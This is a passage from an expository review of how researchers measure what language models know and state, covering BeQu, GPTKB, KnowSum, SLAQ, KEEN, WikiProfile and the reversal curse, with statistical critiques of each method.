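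Jafari and colleagues also conclude that current models do much better on precision than on coverage. Their results support this on two of their three prompt sets. On the third, taken from LongFact, three of the six models had higher coverage than precision, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (44.4% coverage, 28.6% precision).

The precision figures look too low. GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored 13.3%, while GPT-4o's scored over 90% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model, but a lack of evidence more likely explains the gap. The documents retrieved for a biography yielded only about 11 reference facts on average, so many true claims probably had no support. Having too few reference facts distorts both precision and recall, because true claims are marked as unsupported and omitted facts are not counted if they are missing from the reference collection.

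Coverage resembles a fixed-set score, since a list decides which facts count. But the model still has to bring each fact up. If v(f) is the chance that an answer mentions fact f, and a(f) is the chance that the model gets f right when it does, then on average:

coverage = Σ w(f) v(f) a(f)

The fixed-set score is the same sum without v(f), if the model is equally accurate on facts it volunteers and facts it is asked for. A model can therefore have low coverage because it gets many facts wrong or because it leaves many out.

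### BeQu's open prompts

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) measures both the precision and the coverage of what models state from memory. Its benchmark, BeQu, contains 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, excluding those with short articles and those that a language model judged uninformative, ambiguous or unsuitable. The prompt names a subject and asks for all the facts the model knows about it as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). It suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that doesn't know the subject should return an empty list.

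For each subject, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Llama 4 Scout extracted about 110 reference facts per subject from the article and the search snippets, 85% of them from the snippets. A separate model, Gemma 4 26B, measured precision by checking whether passages from the documents supported each triple, and coverage by checking whether the tested model's triples, taken together, implied each reference fact.

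In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models on 500 of the subjects, five times each. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the newer models that led AA-Omniscience that October. The table shows seven of the 20.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
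| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4% | 12.4% | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 0.340 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision of the 20 models, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage. No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the main limit is how much models leave out.

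The models may still know the rest. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Its coverage for people was only 13.5%, with a precision of 81.6%. The researchers suspect that it abstained deliberately, possibly as a side effect of safety training. Without the 32 empty answers, coverage would be about 20%, close to the model's figures for locations and artifacts. But abstention probably isn't the only reason models do badly on people, who were also DeepSeek V3.2's worst category, with a precision of just 35%.

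Claude Opus 4.6 provides clearer evidence because Giordano and Razniewski changed only its reasoning effort, not its parameters. At low effort, it gave no triples for 90 of the 500 subjects, averaged about 11 triples per subject and had a coverage of 17.2%. At high effort, it gave none for 15 subjects and averaged about 23 triples. Its coverage rose to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. More reasoning might help a model retrieve facts, but they attribute the change mainly to a greater tendency to state them.

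Scores for successive OpenAI models follow a similar pattern. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.165, barely above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.135. GPT-5.1 rose to 0.417, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.234, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.443. Precision stayed between 75% and 88% throughout, so nearly all of the change in F1 came from coverage. A change in how readily the models state the facts they know is a far better explanation than a change in how much they know. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 knew about as little as GPT-3.5 Turbo, or that GPT-5.1 gained a great deal of knowledge and GPT-5.2 lost much of it.

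The reference list also limits what the 35% means. For a sample of 100 subjects, the researchers collected 200 web documents instead of 20 and found that the smaller collection held about 41% of the information in the larger one. A model could know many facts that weren't counted because they were missing from the list.

Many entries in the reference list also seem to overlap. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 23 triples, some of them wrong, yet they covered 30.6% of about 110 reference facts, or roughly 34. A fact that appears in several web snippets can count several times, which gives well-known facts extra weight.

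Some of the entries aren't useful facts. When the researchers gave the judge the reference facts as if a model had stated them, it found support for 91% of those from Wikipedia but only 56% of those from the web, partly because it received the wrong passages and partly because the web facts were noisy or off-topic. Off-topic facts don't belong in even a perfectly informed model's answer, so nobody should expect 100% coverage.

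The judge agreed with people on 80% of 200 test items (84% for precision and 75% for coverage). It accepted only 2.2% of the false triples that the researchers made by swapping the objects of Wikipedia facts with those of other subjects, so its errors probably lower the scores more than they raise them. Because all models were tested with the same list and judge, the comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The comparisons still reflect how much each model tends to state as well as how much it knows.

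The wording of the prompt affects the balance between coverage and precision. Asking GPT-5.4 for more facts raised its coverage from 20.7% to 27.4% and lowered its precision from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%. Requiring all models to use a standard set of relations raised precision and lowered coverage.

Open prompts can also reveal errors that a list of true facts would miss. Giordano and Razniewski invented 100 subjects, some plausible and some absurd, such as the "Milan Flying Public Transport System", so the correct response was always an empty list. GPT-5.4 listed supposed facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

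### Following the model from subject to subject

BeQu doesn't specify which facts to state, but its designers still chose the subjects. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, let the model supply those as well. They used the same prompt, which BeQu later borrowed, to build GPTKB, a knowledge base made entirely from the answers of GPT-4o-mini. The procedure, known as recursive extraction, works as follows:

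1. Start with one subject. The researchers chose Vannevar Bush, an engineer who envisioned linked documents decades before the web.
2. Ask the model for everything it knows about the subject, as triples.
3. Have the model pick out the objects that are named things, such as MIT, and ignore dates and descriptive phrases.
4. Put the new names in a queue and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each.
5. At the end, merge relations that mean the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and merge duplicate people.

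Hu and colleagues stopped at the tenth layer of names, after 27 hours and $3,500 in fees, including trial runs. They had asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million names, and it returned facts about 2.9 million of them, 101 million triples in all.

The researchers checked a sample of 1,000 of these triples by running a web search for each and having a Llama model compare the triple with the results. The Llama model judged 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. Precision is about 31% if none of the plausible triples are true and about 92% if all of them are. Some subjects were plainly invented, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Stronger models did better in smaller runs of about 20,000 subjects, where web searches confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's.

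The size of the knowledge base also depends on the prompt, which suggests figures of 10 and 50 triples. GPT-4o-mini gave 10 triples for 860,000 subjects and 50 for another 66,000, and most other subjects had numbers close to these. A prompt with different figures would probably have produced a different total from the same model.

Later, the same group spent over $14,000 on GPTKB v1.5, which contains about 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. Ghosh and colleagues audited it and judged 75% of sampled triples true. This share held steady from layer to layer, even though fewer and fewer of the subjects had a Wikidata entry. They infer that the model's knowledge extends well into the long tail.

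This is compatible with the finding that models are less accurate on rare facts, because the model could state any facts about each obscure subject, or none. It can be fairly accurate on the rare facts it states and still do badly on rare facts that an evaluator picks. The steady 75% is an output-based score, so it covers only the facts the model states, and exposure still determines which facts those are.

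Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects, and conclude that the model is less accurate than benchmarks suggest. The comparison is loose, because MMLU is multiple-choice and also tests reasoning. Processing introduced some of the errors in the knowledge base. Of 50 triples the auditors could not verify, 32 had a wrong object, nine had a non-existent, ambiguous or obscure subject, and nine had a dubious relation, which the auditors blame mostly on the merging step.

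The audit also found material that hardly anyone would have put in a benchmark. GPT-4.1 produced tens of thousands of image file names for logos, cover art and signatures. The dates in its triples spiked at 1753 and 1758, when Carl Linnaeus published the works that founded the modern naming of plants and animals. The main argument for open extraction is that it can find such material without anyone having to think of it first.

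One part of the audit tested whether GPT-4.1 knew facts that were missing from the knowledge base. If the knowledge base lists B as A's spouse, it should also list A as B's spouse, but only 16% of spouse facts appeared in both directions. The auditors asked the model directly for 100 of the missing counterparts. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, nothing in 13%, and a different answer in the rest. So the model usually couldn't produce these facts even when asked, though some of the original marriages may have been false.

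### Different runs, different facts

If extraction lists what a model knows, repeating it should give the same list. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this with small knowledge bases on ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the companies in Germany's DAX 40 share index. They built each one ten times with GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of zero.

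The runs on Babylon were similar in size, averaging 1,670 named things with a standard deviation of about 200, but their contents differed much more. On average, two runs shared 33% of all the different names that appeared in either. For two lists of equal length, that is about half of each list. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, like "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When the researchers also counted names with nearly the same meaning, the share with a match rose to 58%. The DAX runs agreed most, with 69%.

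Extraction reaches a name only if an earlier answer mentions it, so one omission can also exclude the names that would have been found through it. "Celestial Bull" had the same seven triples in two of the ten Babylon runs and none in the other eight. All ten runs used the same model, so a subject's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model doesn't know about it. Popular subjects appeared more consistently than obscure ones. Comparing only the names that three runs shared raised the agreement from 58% to 75%.

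Changing the language or the model made a bigger difference. In Turkish, GPT-4.1-mini named 412 things connected with Babylon. In Italian, it had named 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours, but many were slight variations on earlier names. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 names after 96 hours and was still running. Its list included Iraq's central bank, which has little to do with Babylon. In runs like these, a larger total is a sign that the process is malfunctioning.

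The total can also change a great deal depending on which names are treated as the same entity. Giordano and colleagues built a later version of the system that merges duplicate names as it runs. On Babylon with Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 662 distinct entities across runs with the standard setting and produced 1,104 in a run with a more cautious setting. One of the researchers checked a sample of merges and found that 78% were correct.

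Hu et al. and Giordano et al. both describe extracted knowledge as a lower bound on what a model holds. This is reasonable for true, distinct triples, but the raw total isn't a lower bound because it also includes false and duplicate ones.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly brings out more facts, even about a single subject. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs it gave about 21 triples each, and those runs together produced 79 different triples. A typical answer therefore contained roughly a quarter of what repeated asking produced, or somewhat more if paraphrases are counted as the same triple.

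### Estimating what has not come up yet

Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. The best clue is the number of species they saw only once or twice. If there are many of these, there are probably many others that they narrowly missed. In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used this reasoning to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

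Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply it to language models in a method called KnowSum. To estimate how many mathematical theorems a model knows, they asked it 30,000 times for a list of 20, at a temperature of 1. They discarded names they could not find on Wikipedia or in two mathematical databases, and merged names that led to the same page. They then counted the theorems that came up exactly once (n₁), exactly twice (n₂) and so on, and used these counts to estimate how many new ones would appear if they collected t times as many answers again.

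The formula follows from a simple model of chance. Suppose a theorem comes up λ times on average in the answers collected so far, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The probability that it hasn't come up yet but will do so in the further answers is:

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)) = e^(−λ) × (λt − (λt)²/2! + (λt)³/3! − …)

The probability of a theorem coming up exactly s times so far is e^(−λ)λˢ/s!. The right-hand side is therefore t times the probability of exactly one appearance, minus t² times the probability of exactly two, and so on. Summing over all theorems, and using the observed counts in place of the expected ones, gives the Good–Turing estimate:

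unseen = t n₁ − t² n₂ + t³ n₃ − …

When t is above 1, the powers of t grow quickly and the estimate swings wildly. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version, which keeps only the first k terms and shrinks each of them:

unseen = Σ −(−t)ˢ × P(s) × n_s, for s = 1 to k

P(s) is the probability of at least s successes in k trials when each succeeds with probability 1/(1 + t).

Suppose a model has named 150 different theorems, 40 of them once, 20 twice and 10 three times. With k = 3 and t = 1, the values of P(s) are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8, so asking the same number of times again should produce 35 − 10 + 1.25, or about 26, new theorems. With t = 100, the counts 40, 20 and 10 are multiplied by 2.94, −2.92 and 0.97, which gives about 69 unseen theorems. The 150 theorems already named are then about 68% of the estimated total of 219.

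Another model might also name 150 theorems, but only 10 of them once, 10 twice and 10 three times. The same calculation then gives about 10 unseen theorems. Two models that name the same number of theorems can therefore have quite different estimated totals.

Li and colleagues report that models typically express 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but only 14 of the 36 ratios they give for theorems and diseases fall in that range. The ratios cover nine models, with a strict and a broad definition of each term, and run from 19% to 100%. The table shows seven models under the strict definition of a theorem.

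| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. The researchers consider this the expected order because GPT-4o had more training data. But by the same estimates, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters knows more theorems than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows only about 200. Neither result is a believable measure of mathematical knowledge.

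More likely, the estimate partly measures how varied a model's lists are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named just 120 different theorems in 30,000 lists, which suggests it kept repeating the same ones. When a model does this, few theorems come up only once or twice, so the formula gives a low estimate of how many remain unseen. A small model with more erratic output will produce more rare names, and the check against the databases removes those that don't exist. A higher temperature and clearer instructions also raised the estimated totals, though neither gives a model new knowledge.

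Knowing a theorem's name is also different from knowing the theorem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model could receive credit for naming a theorem it cannot state.

The extrapolation is well tested only for small increases in the number of answers. The researchers hid part of their data and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part would contain. The predictions were close when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. But the totals in the table assume 100 times as many further answers as the researchers collected.

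Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates level off at around 80. This is a weak reason, because the formula makes the estimates level off whether or not the model has run out of theorems. As t grows, the multipliers approach fixed numbers. For k = 3 these are 3, −3 and 1, and the multipliers in the example above are already close to these, at 2.94, −2.92 and 0.97.

At best, KnowSum estimates how many theorems a model would eventually produce with a particular prompt and settings. It can't count facts that the prompt almost never elicits, and a model can store an answer but fail to produce it in 1,000 tries at a direct question.

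### A wider prompt or a joint measure

Asking about each subject separately makes exposure more even. BeQu samples triples so that each subject counts equally, however many facts the model gives about it. This should narrow the gap between an output-based score and a fixed-set score, since the gap depends on how unevenly a model distributes its claims. But the model still selects which facts to give about each subject, and a subject drops out of the precision score if the model returns an empty list for it.

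GPTKB and KnowSum are therefore output-based methods with a very wide prompt. They can find true and false beliefs that no evaluator would have thought to test, but they can't show that a model lacks a fact. BeQu's coverage score comes closer to combining the two approaches, because its reference list specifies which facts count. The score would measure knowledge only if someone also asked the model directly about the facts it left out, as Ghosh and colleagues did for 100 marriages.

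## Why a model can know a fact and still not state it correctly

A model that answers a direct question wrongly may still have the fact stored. To check, researchers have tested models on the same facts in several ways, which separates the effect of how a model is asked from the effect of which facts it is asked about.

### The same questions, alone and in groups

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* introduced a test called SLAQ, in which a model answers each of 3,000 questions once by itself and once in a longer request that lists five questions on one topic. The five questions on the Punic Wars, for example, cover when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them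 popular and half obscure, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Of 16 open models tested, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time than in groups of five. For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model's two answers were both right or both wrong. For the remaining facts, about a quarter, adding four other questions changed whether the model was right.

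The researchers treat this narrow range as a sign that all the models are about equally consistent, but chance agreement depends on accuracy. Two wrong answers count as a match even when they differ, so a model that gets 40% of the questions right in each format would match itself on 52% of them by chance (0.4² + 0.6²). At 20% accuracy, the figure is 68%. A match rate of 75% therefore indicates much less consistency in a weak model than in a stronger one. For every model in the study, most matches were pairs of wrong answers.

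In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model. But each long request lists the questions in the order o3-mini wrote them, and o3-mini may have started with basic facts and moved on to details. The paper doesn't give accuracy by position for the questions asked one at a time, which would show whether the fifth questions were harder anyway. Omissions also count as errors, so some of the drop may come from questions the model skipped. Shuffling the five questions would show how much of the decline is due to position.

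The researchers also found that after four correct answers in a row, models got the next one right 57% of the time, but after three wrong answers in a row, only 24% of the time. They conclude that each answer makes another of the same kind more likely. However, a mix of easy and hard topics would produce the same pattern even if no answer affected the next. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half. Three errors in a row make it about 95% likely that the topic is a hard one, so the chance that the next answer is correct drops from 45% to about 23%. A better test is to plant an error and measure the accuracy of what follows. In the response-length study with GPT-4o, a planted error lowered the accuracy of the next sentence by only half a percentage point.

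To look for an internal cause, the researchers switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time and recorded which ones mattered for each answer. The important components overlapped more when a model was right both times than when it was right only once (0.32 against 0.27, where 1 is complete overlap). Using several such measures, a simple classifier distinguished the two cases about three quarters of the time, against half for guessing. However, when only one answer is right, the two answers also contain different words, which alone might change which components matter.

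SLAQ gives good evidence that a model can be right or wrong about the same fact depending on the request. It doesn't measure accuracy on facts that a model volunteers, because the user asks for the fact in both formats.

### One estimate for questions and biographies

If short answers and free text draw on the same stored knowledge, one internal signal should predict accuracy in both. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, looked for such a signal in the way a model processes a name. Their method, KEEN, works as follows:

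1. Give the model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon.
2. Read off the hidden states for the last token of the name, which are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for that token. KEEN uses three layers about three quarters of the way through the network.
3. Rescale the three lists and average them into a single list, z.
4. Calculate the predicted accuracy as σ(θ · z), where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

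A probe is a small model trained on another model's internal numbers. Gottesman and Geva trained one set of probes to predict accuracy on short questions about 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions per subject. They trained another set to predict the FActScores of biographies. On subjects held out from training, the predictions correlated with question-answering accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, and with FActScore at 0.66 to 0.77 across two.

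When the question-answering probes were applied to the biographies, their predictions had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.62 with FActScore, although the two datasets had almost no subjects in common. A model therefore tends to write accurately about the people about whom it also answers questions accurately, and its internal state when it processes a person's name reflects this.

The shared cause may be mostly how much text exists about each person. Raw Wikipedia page views predicted both scores poorly, with correlations below 0.4. But when Gottesman and Geva used a logarithmic version of page views, it correlated at 0.65 with the FActScores of one model, Vicuna 13B, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN did better in the other comparisons.

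A correlation of about 0.6 accounts for only 36% to 38% of the variation between subjects, so the two scores also differ for other reasons. KEEN can't identify those reasons because it gives only one estimate per subject. For example, it might predict 55% accuracy on Napoleon without showing whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

Gottesman and Geva also fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia text about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 16 percentage points on average, and the KEEN estimate, which is based on the model's internal signal, rose by 18. On other subjects, accuracy fell but the KEEN estimates hardly changed.

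To find out whether the model had lost those facts, the researchers selected 85 subjects on which accuracy had dropped from 50% to 24% while the estimate stayed level. They copied the subject's hidden states from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-to-last layer, skipping most of the later layers. This brought accuracy back to within about a percentage point of the original 50%. The model still had the information, but its later layers were preventing it from reaching the answer. Because the researchers chose subjects with this mismatch, the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are.

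*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for specialized subjects, reports a similar split. A model's score on TriviaQA fell from 65.03% to 43.95%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests, MedMCQA and MMLU, held steady or rose slightly. This evidence is weaker because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts, so the model may no longer be able to recognize the TriviaQA answers it stopped giving.

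### Ranking the right answer first

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that doesn't require the model to write the answer. They collect many possible answers to a question, give each one a score, and form every pair of a correct answer and an incorrect one. Then:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks possible answers to a question better than every external score. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as the probability of writing the answer or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe applied to the model's hidden state after the question and a possible answer.

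One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
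| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By its writing probabilities, Gemma looks badly informed. According to the probe, it knows the answer perfectly.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using about 1,700 questions and sampling 1,000 answers per question. The internal score was higher than every external one for all three models, by 40% on average. This is relative, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The probability of "True" was always the best external score, so asking a model to check an answer reveals some of the knowledge that seems hidden when it writes one.

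For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the true answer to the list of candidates. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when they counted only the cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. Repeated sampling therefore can't prove that a model doesn't know a fact.

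These missing candidates limit how much a probe can improve accuracy. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Using the probe to select from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had been added to the candidates.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The researchers tested only three small models and four relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. They also trained the probe on other questions about the same four relations, while the external scores involved no such training, so some of the gap may come from what the probe learned about good answers to such questions. Luck may also explain some cases where the true answer came first. A random ranking would put the true answer above nine wrong ones one time in ten, but rarely above hundreds.

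A test that needs no probe also suggests that models know facts they fail to state. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so the improvement depended on the token being correct.

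The first token also reveals part of the answer. If a model is unsure whether to answer BMW or Volvo, supplying "Vol" rules out BMW. The gains were larger when the first token had more letters, which suggests that this hint contributes to them. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with incorrect ones that led to the same type of answer and had been about equally likely beforehand. Models continued the correct openings more confidently, which is better evidence of stored knowledge than the number of corrected errors. But without the answer key, trying different first letters helped little, because the models still ranked their own wrong openings higher.

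Producing an answer is therefore harder than recognizing it. In FACTOR's annotation study, models also often ranked a true sentence first and then wrote a false one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can narrow this gap by rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers. This only works if the model sometimes produces the right answer, so it probably wouldn't help with the facts that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

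### How much the strongest models store

Probes need access to a model's internal numbers, which developers of commercial models rarely provide. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions and answers. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tests for each.

One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two tests measure encoding. In one, the model is given the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", and has to complete the sentence, and in the other it has to answer a question that follows the same opening. Four tests measure knowledge without this context. Two are direct questions, where the model has to name the bassist, and two are reverse questions, where it is given the bassist and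 has to name the band. The remaining four tests are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

A model answers each test eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The definitions then differ in strictness:

- The model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests.
- The model knows a fact if it passes all four knowledge tests.

Calderon and colleagues also ran the knowledge tests with "thinking", where the model writes intermediate text before it answers. The table shows eight of their 13 models.

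| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

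They conclude that the strongest models store nearly all of these facts and that recall is now the main problem.

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 93% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of two tests for 99.5% of the facts (1 − 0.07²) and all four tests for only 75% (0.93⁴). Gemini 3 Pro's real figures, 98% and 72%, are close to these, even though the example treats all tests as equally hard. Calderon and colleagues checked that their findings hold when the share of correct answers needed to pass a test is set above or below half, but that check did not vary the one-of-two and four-of-four rules.

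A model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass another, which makes the effect smaller. Comparing encoding with the direct questions alone would be fairer, since the encoding tests require the same answer. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, or about 79% of all facts. The difference between encoding and recall is then about 16 percentage points, roughly half the 33 in the headline figures, but recall is still a problem for GPT-5.

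The encoding figures could also be too high if the passage gives away the answer. WikiProfile was designed to exclude facts that are easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B's pass rate of 14% suggests that it mostly does. A stronger model might still infer some answers from the context without having stored them. The percentages also don't apply to knowledge in general, because Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts that developers are likely to include in training.

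Larger models seem to recall a greater share of the facts they store, judging by Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma 3 family. Without thinking, the 1B model recalled about 6% of the facts it had stored, the 4B model 24%, the 12B model 37% and the 27B model 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless argue that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. The share of all facts that a model stores but can't recall does rise with model size at first, but partly because a very small model stores few facts.

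*LUMOS* (2026) also finds that models' answers improve relative to a probe as the models get larger. It separates facts that were in a model's training data from facts that were not. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did relatively better on the probe than in their answers, but only for facts they had seen in training. The difference was smaller at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and had reversed at 32 billion. The comparison uses rankings, so it can't measure how many facts a model stores but fails to state.

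### Rare facts

PopQA and Head-to-Tail showed that models do worse on unpopular subjects. Calderon and colleagues tested whether models fail to store these facts or fail to recall them, by comparing facts from the least viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points.

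The scoring rules also affect this result. If results on the four questions were independent, pass rates of 96% and 89% on each question would give almost exactly the reported recall figures (0.96⁴ is 85% and 0.89⁴ is 63%). A 7-point difference on one question would become 21 points on four. With the same pass rates, the encoding rule would shrink the difference to about one point. If the two phrasings in each direction always gave the same result and only the two directions were independent, the difference on a single question would be about 12 points.

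Strong models recall rare facts less reliably than popular ones, but a fixed-set test with one question per fact would probably find a smaller gap than WikiProfile does. These results also don't refute the earlier evidence that models need enough relevant documents to learn a fact. The encoding gap between rare and popular facts was much larger in the smaller Gemma models, so storage is still a large part of the problem for them.

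### The reversal curse

The direction of a question affects whether a model can state a fact, because models learn to predict text from left to right. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they tested this with invented celebrities, so that the model couldn't have learned the reverse from other texts. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first.

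*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that more data doesn't remove it, because a rare fact may appear in only one direction even in an enormous body of text. They suggest training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions.

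In WikiProfile, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. If success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other, it would pass all four questions for about 61% of these facts, and it actually passed them for about 65%. Success in one direction is therefore a surprisingly weak predictor of success in the other.

On the multiple-choice versions, the disadvantage disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it.

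Another explanation is that the answer options let the model use the direction it learned. One reverse question is which band Bobby Paterson formed, and the multiple-choice version includes "Love and Money" as an option. The model can go through the options and recall each band's bassist. It may also rule out "Friends Again", one of the wrong options, because the question mentions three former members of that band. Passing the multiple-choice version shows that the model stores some connection between the band and the bassist, but it doesn't show that the connection works from the bassist to the band.

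This also limits what we can infer about free text from multiple-choice scores. Someone who asks for a biography of Paterson gives the model no list of bands, so the model has to make the connection in the harder direction. GPT-4.1 failed in a similar way on most of the reversed marriages in the GPTKB audit.

### Thinking before answering

Reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts, even when the question doesn't require it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Each model's parameters were the same in both settings, so any difference came from how the model used them. Most of the questions asked for a single fact. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions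 labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones.

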